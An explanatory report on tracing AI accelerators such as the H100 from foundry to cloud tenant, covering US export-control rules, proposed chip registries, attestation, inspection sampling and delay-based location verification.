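# Tracking AI chips to training clusters, and the duties of cloud providers

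## AI chips, clusters and rented computing power

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used in AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Developers use accelerators to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers over weeks or months, and then for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators working together as a cluster. Governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because few companies can make them and because they are physical goods that pass through factories, warehouses and customs.

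The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries since 2022. Since 19 November 2026, it has also restricted renting out the chips' computing power to companies from those countries. These rules depend on knowing where the chips are and who uses them. Safety rules for developers of powerful models could use the same information, though nearly all of the law so far serves export control.

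### From the factory to the tenant

Nvidia, the American company that designs the widely used H100 accelerator, has no chip factory and orders its chips from a foundry, TSMC in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, calls such a foundry a front-end fabricator, meaning a firm that creates circuits on the surface of a silicon wafer through processes such as photolithography, etching and deposition. SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, separates this wafer fabrication from the "back-end" work of assembly, testing and packaging, in which a packager cuts up the wafer, joins each processor to its memory and checks that the result works. Some foundries do their own packaging, while others pass the wafers to a contractor called an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT). In American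 law, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for both foundries and OSATs.

The finished H100 then usually goes to a server maker, which mounts it on a board with others and adds ordinary processors and network cards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware, points out that chip vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be the server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Nvidia's accounts can therefore show a chip as sold while it sits in an assembler's warehouse. After the server reaches its buyer, installation can take weeks or months more.

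Large cloud companies can buy directly from server makers. Smaller buyers often go through a distributor or reseller, each of which adds an owner to the chip's history. Freight forwarders and banks may handle the goods or the paperwork without owning the chip. Export law calls them intermediate consignees and reserves "purchaser" for the person abroad who has agreed to buy. The server finally goes into a data centre, which may belong to the server's owner or to a colocation company that supplies only space, power and cooling.

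The last party is the tenant, who rents the computing power. The tenant receives no hardware, can log in over a network from any country, and may never learn which chips did the work. The rental leaves a cloud bill rather than the delivery note or hardware invoice that every earlier handover leaves.

### What counts as a cluster, and who is in charge of it

An H100 server commonly holds eight accelerators. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and in some newer Nvidia designs a rack of 72 accelerators behaves almost like one machine. A site is a building or campus with an address and a power supply. An inspector could count all of these in person.

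A cluster is harder to identify because it is defined by how its accelerators are connected. They must be networked closely enough to work on one computation. One site can house several clusters for different tenants, and one cluster can extend across several buildings. The November 2026 rule allows for this by counting computing power at a single data centre or across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

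Several parties can also share control of a cluster. The owner has title to the hardware, the operator keeps it running, a reseller rents capacity and rents it out again, and the user decides what to compute. One company can fill all these roles, as Google does when it trains its own models on its own chips. Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies focused on AI, such as CoreWeave) and rents it out to its own customers, who may therefore be using hardware that Microsoft neither owns nor operates. Ownership can also be split. Epoch AI describes data centres partly owned by outside investors through joint ventures or special-purpose companies, and chips used as collateral for loans.

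### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch has the most detailed public figures on chip ownership. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Each TPUv7, an accelerator Google designed, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

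Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. "Hyperscaler" is the industry's word for companies with data centres on this scale. Google held the most, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented from clouds abroad.

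The companies that build the best-known models are mostly absent from the list of owners. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states outright that most frontier developers, meaning those at the leading edge of AI capability, do not own the chips they use for training and inference. In September 2026 the organisation published a separate set of estimates for use, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five developers at the end of 2025:

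| Developer | Computing power in use (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, which also rents |
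| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own group, SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the total is near 20 million, and the five developers use roughly 30% of it. This rough calculation combines two sets of estimates, but it agrees with the tentative finding in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) that most AI computing power goes elsewhere, to recommendation systems, other cloud customers and smaller developers. A list of the largest chip owners therefore doesn't reliably show who is training large models. Even Google, which trains large models itself, divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside customers. SpaceX's AI arm used to be the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its hardware, but SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

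These numbers are good enough to show a regulator the broad structure of the market. They come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports rather than a count of chips. For Nvidia's customers, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. The developers' totals are often based on how much electricity they report using. Epoch does not track which country an owner's chips are in, and its method cannot trace individual chips.

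### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

American export rules have their own unit, total processing performance or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the legal entry for advanced chips, which bears the number 3A090, around this measure. The technical notes to the entry give the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets already count them as two, so with a data-sheet figure the sum is simply operations per second, in trillions, times bit length.

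Nvidia rates the most powerful version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the chip performs about half as many operations per second, but each is twice as wide, so the TPP is the same. TPP includes bit length so that a designer cannot get a chip under a legal limit by quoting its speed on wider numbers. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for tables in which half the entries are zero, but TPP is based on the speed for full tables.

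BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips exported from the United States to China eligible for more lenient license review if they fall below two limits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a cap on memory speed. Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory, falls below both.

The rules measure a group of chips by aggregate TPP, which is the sum of each integrated circuit's TPP, according to the regulatory text reposted by CustomsMobile. The remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million equals about 758 H100s, close to the "about 750" reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch.

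Adding up the TPP of many chips is easy, but the total doesn't show how the chips are connected. Ninety-five unconnected servers holding 760 H100s have the same aggregate TPP as 760 H100s in one tight cluster, though only the cluster is much use for a large training run. TPP is also a rate, so it doesn't measure how much work a chip has done. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 whether it spends a day switched off or running at its rated peak, which would amount to about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

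### How American export control works

BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each type a number, such as 3A090 for advanced chips or 4A090 for computers that contain them. The number, the destination and the recipient determine whether a shipment needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a specific transaction. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without a licence under stated conditions.

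The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. BIS defines a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a company in Malaysia sells its H100 servers to another company there, American law can apply to the sale.

US export controls can also apply to chips that have never been in the United States, which matters a great deal because the main foundry is in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made chip comes under American jurisdiction if certain American technology or software was used directly to produce it, or if it was made by a plant or major plant equipment that is itself a product of such technology. The rules also include conditions about destination, which BIS has revised several times.

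Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that the strictest treatment applies to Macau and Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as restricted wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Because of this rule, BIS starts from a presumption of denial when an exporter applies to send H200s from the United States to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. Yet since January 2026, it reviews applications to send them to customers in China case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

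Much of the law depends on what the exporter knew. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and it can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. A seller who suspects where the servers are going and deliberately avoids asking therefore risks liability. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution with the Justice Department and BIS over sales to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that the BIS part of the resolution was based on what the company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew.

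This scheme regulates the movement of things, so it fitted renting badly. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and treats the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from it. Before that rule, a Chinese company that needed a licence to receive an H100 in Singapore could often rent one there without a licence.

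### Five questions about one chip

To find out whether a particular company is training a powerful model, a regulator must establish which chips are involved, where they are, which cluster they belong to, whose work that cluster is running, and what that work is.

A serial number and Nvidia's sales record identify the chip and its first buyer. If that buyer was a server maker, the record ends before the chip reaches a data centre. A confirmed address shows which building the chip is in, but the H100s there may form one cluster of ten thousand or fifty small clusters for fifty tenants. The network layout shows how much computing power a single tenant could use, but not who the tenant is. The contract may name a reseller, or a subsidiary whose parent company is in another country.

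Identifying the company behind a cluster does not show what the cluster is used for. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its users, so an inspector who knew that a cluster was OpenAI's would still not know which of the two it was running.

Information about a chip's identity, location, user and workload goes out of date at different speeds. A chip keeps its identity for life and may stay in one building for years, but a cloud company can reassign it to a new tenant in minutes, and the tenant can switch from inference to training without telling anyone. An export rule depends mostly on where the chips are and who uses them. A safety rule that applied to anyone who trains a model above a certain size would depend on what the cluster is doing,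 which is the hardest of these to learn from records of chip sales.

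## Recording a chip's identity and owners

Provenance is the record of who made a chip, who has held it and where it has been. Regulators need this record to tell whether an H100 found in a data centre got there legally and, when looking for hidden clusters, to notice that chips have gone missing. The record has to tie a particular chip to a series of companies. A serial number, a cryptographic identity or an invoice can't do this alone, though people often assume it can.

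### Serial numbers, attested identities and ownership records

Manufacturers print a serial number on the product and often burn it into the chip as well, so that software can read it. A seller and an inspector can use the number to refer to the same chip, provided both are honest, but anyone who has seen it can put it on another label or type it into a form.

An attested identity is much harder to copy. The chip holds a secret and uses it to sign statements, so a person can confirm remotely that a statement came from that chip.

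An ownership record, such as an invoice or a register entry, links a chip to a company on a certain date, but the company may have sold the chip since.

Provenance requires a record of every change of ownership, tied to the same chip identity. For example, Nvidia's books might show that it sold an H100 to a server maker, while a data centre in Malaysia has an invoice for the same chip from a reseller. Both documents can be genuine without showing who owned the chip in between.

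It also matters whether the recorded serial number belongs to the server or the chip. A server and each of its eight accelerators have separate serial numbers. If a technician replaces a faulty accelerator, one chip leaves the building but the server's number stays the same, so an auditor who reads only the label on the case will miss the change.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

The proof uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs with the private key, which never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. At the factory, the maker fixes the private key in the chip's circuits, where ordinary software cannot read it. The maker then signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.

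To check the chip later, a verifier sends it a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs the number and returns it. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's public key. The number has to be new each time because a dishonest owner could otherwise record one signed answer and replay it for years after selling the chip.

Nvidia built an identity check into the H100 as part of confidential computing, a feature that lets cloud customers hide their data from the company running the machine. Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip's fuses, tiny links that cannot return to their original state. The H100's signed report contains the verifier's random number and measurements of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. A customer can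 therefore confirm that a rented chip is a real H100 running known firmware before sending it any data.

The chip's reply doesn't tell a regulator who owns the chip, where it is, or what it is being used for. The certificate identifies the maker and the chip but not the buyer, so the reply is the same before and after a sale. A company in Singapore could also forward the challenge over a network to a chip in another country and send back that chip's reply, so confirming the location takes other methods, such as timing the reply. The firmware measurements don't show whether the chip is training a model or running one for users.

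An owner with enough skill can also attack the proof itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, for example by measuring physical side effects of the chip's work to steal its key. An impostor with the key could then answer every challenge correctly. Shavit proposes inspecting some chips in person, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the maker adds tamper-evident packaging.

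The verifier must also trust the maker, which could in principle certify a chip with a hidden back door. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's word, but a Chinese regulator checking American companies probably wouldn't. To address this, Shavit recommends an open design for the part of the chip that protects the keys, so that outsiders can examine the design. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such design, Caliptra.

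### What a registry would record

A chip registry is a database that links each chip to its current owner and, ideally, to all previous owners. In Shavit's version, the record begins as a chain of custody at the foundry. Each company is responsible for the wafers, and later the individual chips, until it passes them on, so the last holder is accountable for any that disappear. Once a chip reaches its final buyer, the registry lists its unique number under that buyer's name. The owner must then report any resale or damage.

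A registry that followed a chip through its whole life would need roughly these entries:

| Event | What the registry would enter | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's identity, model, foundry and packager | The designer, checked against the factories' counts |
| Sale or resale | Seller, buyer, buyer's ultimate parent, date and delivery address | Buyer and seller separately |
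| Rental | The cluster's operator, and any tenant with a long lease on all of it | The owner |
| Repair | The identities of the chips removed and installed | The owner and the repairer |
| Destruction | The chip's identity and evidence of its destruction | The owner and the recycler |

The rental entry deliberately contains little detail. Tenants change so often that a registry naming each one would duplicate every provider's billing records. Providers are better placed to keep track of their tenants.

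Destruction is the easiest entry to fake, since an owner who has secretly sold a chip can report it as scrapped. Shavit would have the authorities investigate if one owner lost a large number of chips or destroyed them beyond recognition. An owner could avoid an investigation by falsely reporting a few chips each month, at about the normal failure rate, so the registry's staff would need to inspect the failed chips, or at least a sample.

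### Who would keep the registry, and who could read it

Shavit's registry has to satisfy governments that don't trust one another, so an international consortium would run it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its members. In February 2024 a group led from the University of Cambridge also proposed an international registry, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to it.

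Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, studied a more modest American version before the 2024 US election. BIS would keep the registry, chip vendors would register what they made, and owners would report transfers. The group considered registration at manufacture fairly easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95% of the market, so BIS would need only two or three companies to comply.

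That figure covers only chips that companies sell, but some of the largest owners design their own, as Google does with its TPUs. A registry that relied only on Nvidia and AMD would leave out a large part of the supply, although adding Google and Amazon would cover most of the missing part.

Convergence Analysis expected far more trouble with transfers. American law has precedents for making American companies report the transfer of sensitive goods, such as weapons. Convergence Analysis found none for requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies, such as a Malaysian reseller and an Indonesian data centre. The United States could claim that power by greatly widening its foreign direct product rules and threatening to cut off companies that didn't comply, but Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object strongly. It also warned that a president could order BIS to build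 the registry but could not normally fund it, and that BIS was already short of money.

The proposals also differ on hardware. Convergence Analysis thought security features on the chip would be hard to implement and easy to bypass, so its registry relies on paperwork. Shavit accepts that a determined owner can defeat these features but uses them anyway, with inspections in case they fail. Shavit has the better argument if the registry is meant to catch deliberate cheating, because a paper registry records whatever its members choose to report. Paperwork may be enough to show BIS where legal buyers keep their chips.

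Deciding who can read the list is a separate problem. An inspector needs the whole list to draw a random sample from it. A rival company or a hostile intelligence service could use the same list to see how much computing power each developer has. A buyer of used servers needs much less, perhaps only to know whether anyone has reported a chip missing, without seeing the owner's name.

The November 2026 rule introduced reports that partly resemble a transfer registry. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, a report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity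 and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could learn that a company in Malaysia received 4,000 H100s in March, but couldn't tell from the report whether an H100 later found in Shanghai was one of them.

### Foundries and packagers

A chip's record should begin at the foundry that makes it, but the foundry may not know what it is making, because its customer supplies the design and says how powerful the chip will be. The American rules for foundries deal mainly with designers who order an AI accelerator and describe it as something weaker, since nobody disputes that a well-known chip like the H100 is an accelerator.

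BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use. BIS (2025) concluded that this was not enough because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal limit. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a product that exceeded the legal limit. The foundry's contract might forbid it to open the design file, and it might struggle to work out the chip's performance even with the file.

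The January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that manufacturers can check. The foundry knows which process generation it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager. The rule covers logic chips that meet certain transistor criteria and are made with processes of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. A foundry or packager that exports such a chip must presume it is a data-centre chip controlled under 3A090.a, unless the company can show otherwise.

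JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out the original ways to overcome the presumption. An approved or authorised designer could attest that the chip was below the performance limit. Alternatively, the foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verify the final transistor count. An approved packager could also verify the count.

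"Approved" means that BIS has vetted the company and put it on a list. "Authorised" is a temporary status for designers that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries and no parent company in a restricted country. An authorised designer must give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS in reports that the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes as quarterly. After a transition period, a designer must apply for approval to be authorised, and it loses the status 180 days after applying.

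The packaging routes allowed a Chinese company to set up a design firm in a third country and order chips that passed the transistor check, without BIS ever examining who owned the firm. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, removed both routes for many designers. According to National Law Review, the change affects designers in the five newly controlled countries and in three of BIS's country groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China), as well as designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status themselves.

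The rule also requires a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this affects Israeli companies, which cannot qualify as authorised and must wait for approval.

The presumption covers many ordinary chips, because manufacturers have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. Three days after the rule took effect, The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC had not confirmed this. The presumption dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* treats it as new. The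 number of designers who could get around it changed in November 2026.

These duties supply the first information a registry needs about a chip: who designed it, who packaged it and whether it is a controlled type. This information describes a design or a shipment and doesn't identify individual chips. A registry would also need the factories' counts of wafers and chips. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, some of which fail testing. Unless someone checks the number of wafers leaving the foundry against the number of working and rejected chips leaving the packager, a working chip can leave as scrap before it is registered.

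### How many chips an inspector must check

Suppose a registry is complete and an inspector wants to know whether its chips are still where their owners claim. Checking all of them would be hopeless, but a random sample can be surprisingly small. If a share f of the registered chips is missing, one random check finds a chip present with probability 1 − f. All n checks find their chips present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of discovering at least one missing chip is therefore

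P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) random checks, where f is the fraction of chips missing. This is roughly 3/f when f is small. The inspector needs 299 checks if 1% of the chips are missing and 2,995 if 0.1% are missing.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing, and hardly at all on the size of the registry as long as it is much larger than the sample. Large owners are therefore harder to check, because the same number of missing chips is a smaller share of their stock. If an owner of 100,000 H100s had diverted 758 of them, just enough to reach the remote-access rule's threshold, 394 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had a million chips, it would take about 3,950 checks.

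If 299 checks find no missing chips, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the chips are missing, but a smaller loss could go undetected. If 0.1% were missing, the same checks would have only a 26% chance of revealing it. One missing chip gives the inspector a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove diversion, because the owner may have forgotten to report a repair.

Shavit applies the same reasoning to the harder task of finding a chip that took part in a forbidden training run. Each chip would save a fingerprint of part of its memory at random times, on average once every ten days. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year, or 0.314% of the chips of an owner who has 100,000. About 95% of the chips in the run would save at least one fingerprint in a 30-day period, so about 0.298% of the owner's chips would hold a fingerprint from the run.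 For a 90% chance of finding one of them, an inspector would need to check 771 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which is about 30 times smaller, the inspector would need to check about 24,300.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors this would take worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that means 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The assumed stock is about one and a half times what Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025, so the estimate is useful for scale. But it depends on chips running firmware that saves the fingerprints and on owners letting inspectors in. It also treats all the world's owners as one, because if they were inspected separately, several companies could each lend a few chips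 to the same run and all pass.

### What breaks the sum

The formula assumes that every registered chip is equally likely to be selected. If owners choose which chips to show, inspectors learn almost nothing about the rest from 299 good results. Long notice also weakens the check, because an owner can bring a diverted chip back before the visit. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected servers to a neutral site. This protects their secrets but also gives them time to fetch a missing server, so the deadline would have to be short.

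An owner can hide missing chips from an inspector by giving substitutes false identities. Suppose 1% of the chips are gone, but the owner has replaced nine out of ten of them with convincing substitutes that carry copied serial numbers. Only 0.1% now look missing, so the inspector needs 2,995 checks instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Requiring each chip to sign a fresh challenge would expose a substitute that had only a copied label, but not one with a stolen key, so the inspectors in Shavit's proposal also look for signs of tampering.

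Inspectors who choose chips from the registry will never select one that was not registered, so they need other evidence to find it. Shavit proposes monitoring production at chip factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Inspectors could also look for data centres that no registered owner had declared.

The largest group of unregistered chips would be those sold before the registry opened. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could probably register their chips using existing asset records. The rest of that computing power, about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, belongs to many more owners, including Chinese companies with little reason to cooperate.

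For an H100 already in use, identity is the easier part, because the chip has had its key since it was made. Nvidia could give the registry a list of the chips it has certified, and owners could claim theirs by having each chip sign a challenge. Any unclaimed chip might be broken, in storage or smuggled, and the list wouldn't show which, but the number unclaimed would be an upper limit on the number missing. For older models without the feature, the registry would have to rely on serial numbers and invoices.

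Nvidia could encourage late registration by refusing repairs and firmware updates for unregistered chips, though a smuggler might accept going without them. The problem also shrinks as newer chips replace older ones, which is a reason to start early, but it would take a long time to become negligible. If just 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 stayed unregistered, that would be about 200,000, or more than 250 times the remote-access rule's threshold.

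## Checking where a chip is

A signed reply alone doesn't show where a chip is, because the owner can forward the challenge to a chip in another country. To check the location independently, a regulator can send an inspector, require the owner to send in the chip by courier, have the device report its position from satellite signals, look up its internet address, or time how long its signed reply takes to arrive.

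These methods differ in precision, and some can't find a chip sitting in a box. The satellite and delay figures in the table come from *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Method | What the regulator gets | Precision | Works on a chip that is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Serial numbers read on site | The building | Yes |
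| Return request | The chip itself | The country, if the deadline is short | Yes |
| Satellite positioning | A position reported by the device | About 3 m in good conditions | No |
| Internet address | The network the device appears to use | Usually a city or a country | No |
| Timed, signed reply | A maximum distance from a known server | About 10 to 1,000 km | No |

### Inspectors, satellites and internet addresses

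Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared methods that BIS could use within about a year. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but intrusive and labour-intensive. Inspectors need a list of what should be in the building, which BIS rarely has. Its licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a given data centre today. Labels can also mislead inspectors. American prosecutors allege that one smuggling group showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work and, for stronger proof, to have the chips cryptographically sign a challenge.

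Inspection by video is cheaper. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera to a rack chosen on the spot and ask them to hold a code up to the lens. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time.

Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly as visits. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Meeting the deadline is weak evidence of where a chip was, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so the proposal also requires owners to use an established courier company. Data centres already replace chips routinely. A study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests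 to add only a small fraction to this, but that depends on the sample size. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, and a sample of 299, enough to detect a 1% loss, would add two-thirds to that number.

Every phone has satellite positioning, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. The civilian signal is also easy to imitate, and IAPS cites researchers who did so with about $200 of equipment. Even when the signal is real, the regulator depends on a report from a device the owner controls.

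Looking up an internet address costs almost nothing, and public databases link blocks of addresses to places. However, the address belongs to the connection, not the chip, so a company can disguise a chip's location by sending its traffic through a machine in another country, as people do to watch foreign television. IAPS expects such checks to catch only especially careless owners.

### How the timing works

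The delay-based check adds timing to the signed challenge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the chip makes an encrypted connection to a "landmark" server in a known place. The server sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. The chip's owner can't alter the server's clock or sign a fresh challenge before it arrives.

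Suppose the chip is d kilometres from the server and signals travel at no more than v kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to cover the distance twice, and the chip needs some time s to sign. The round trip T therefore satisfies

T ≥ 2d/v + s, which gives d ≤ v(T − s)/2.

The server may not know s, but s can't be negative. Leaving it out makes the maximum distance larger, so the result is still safe:

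d ≤ vT/2.

Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 ms therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, up to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A regulator who wants to allow for them would use a limit of 1,500 km instead.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 ms, it is not in Shenzhen. A response from Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms over fibre, and no equipment could bring it below about 17 ms, the round-trip time at the speed of light in a vacuum.

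The check can confirm that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply reveals little about where the chip is. If the reply takes 60 ms, the fibre limit only places the chip within 6,000 km of the server, an area that contains both Singapore and Shenzhen. The chip may be far away, or its traffic may have taken a roundabout route. IAPS gives the example of data sent from Moscow to New York, which can travel 11,050 km although the cities are 7,500 km apart. It also found that the average round trip took about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. An owner can also slow a reply down on purpose.

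Network congestion can only slow a response, so the server should query the chip repeatedly and keep the fastest response. An unsigned implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 attempts. Under the plan, a chip would be flagged only if its results stayed suspicious over hours or days.

IAPS worked through an example with real delays between data centres. A Japanese company says that its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 ms one way between the two cities, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, and no part of China is that close. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 ms, which would show only that the chip was within 4,848 km of Osaka. The regulator would know that the company had failed to show the chip was in Tokyo, but not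 that the chip was in Shanghai.

The Tokyo result assumes that the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. At 300 km per millisecond, about the speed of a radio signal, it could cover about 1,400 km in 4.665 ms. Shanghai is about 1,370 km from Osaka, so the test would no longer rule it out. A regulator who wanted to allow for a fast radio link would need a server closer to Tokyo. IAPS tried the higher speed on real delays and suspects that it could fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

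### Why precision depends on the number of servers

A server can show that a chip is outside restricted territory only if the chip's maximum possible distance from the server is shorter than the server's distance to the nearest restricted territory. In the Tokyo example, the maximum was 933 km, a little more than twice the true distance of about 400 km. If that ratio held elsewhere, a server 1,000 km from the nearest restricted border could clear chips up to about 430 km away.

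Checking the location of a chip near a border requires a nearby server. The Polish port of Gdansk is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a server in Gdansk would need to receive the chip's reply within 1 ms over fibre, so even the time the chip takes to sign its reply may matter. IAPS thought that regions such as North America and Australia would need only a few servers each, East Asia and eastern Europe would need more, and the world would need several dozen at most. It later raised its estimate to 100 to 500.

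Each server gives a circle on a map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. A regulator can shrink this area by replacing the physical speed limit with a statistical one. To do this, the servers time signals to each other over known distances and work out how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The unsigned plan proposes setting the limit at a curve that about 95% of these measurements stay below.

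According to the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024) reached similar precision in the United States with 450. Both groups located ordinary networked computers, not AI chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill of that name, claims precision of about 50 miles (80 km) but cites no measurement. Guaranteeing that a chip is within 80 km of a landmark would require a reply within 0.8 ms. The claim is therefore believable as a statistical estimate, or for a data centre near a landmark, but not as a guarantee for every chip.

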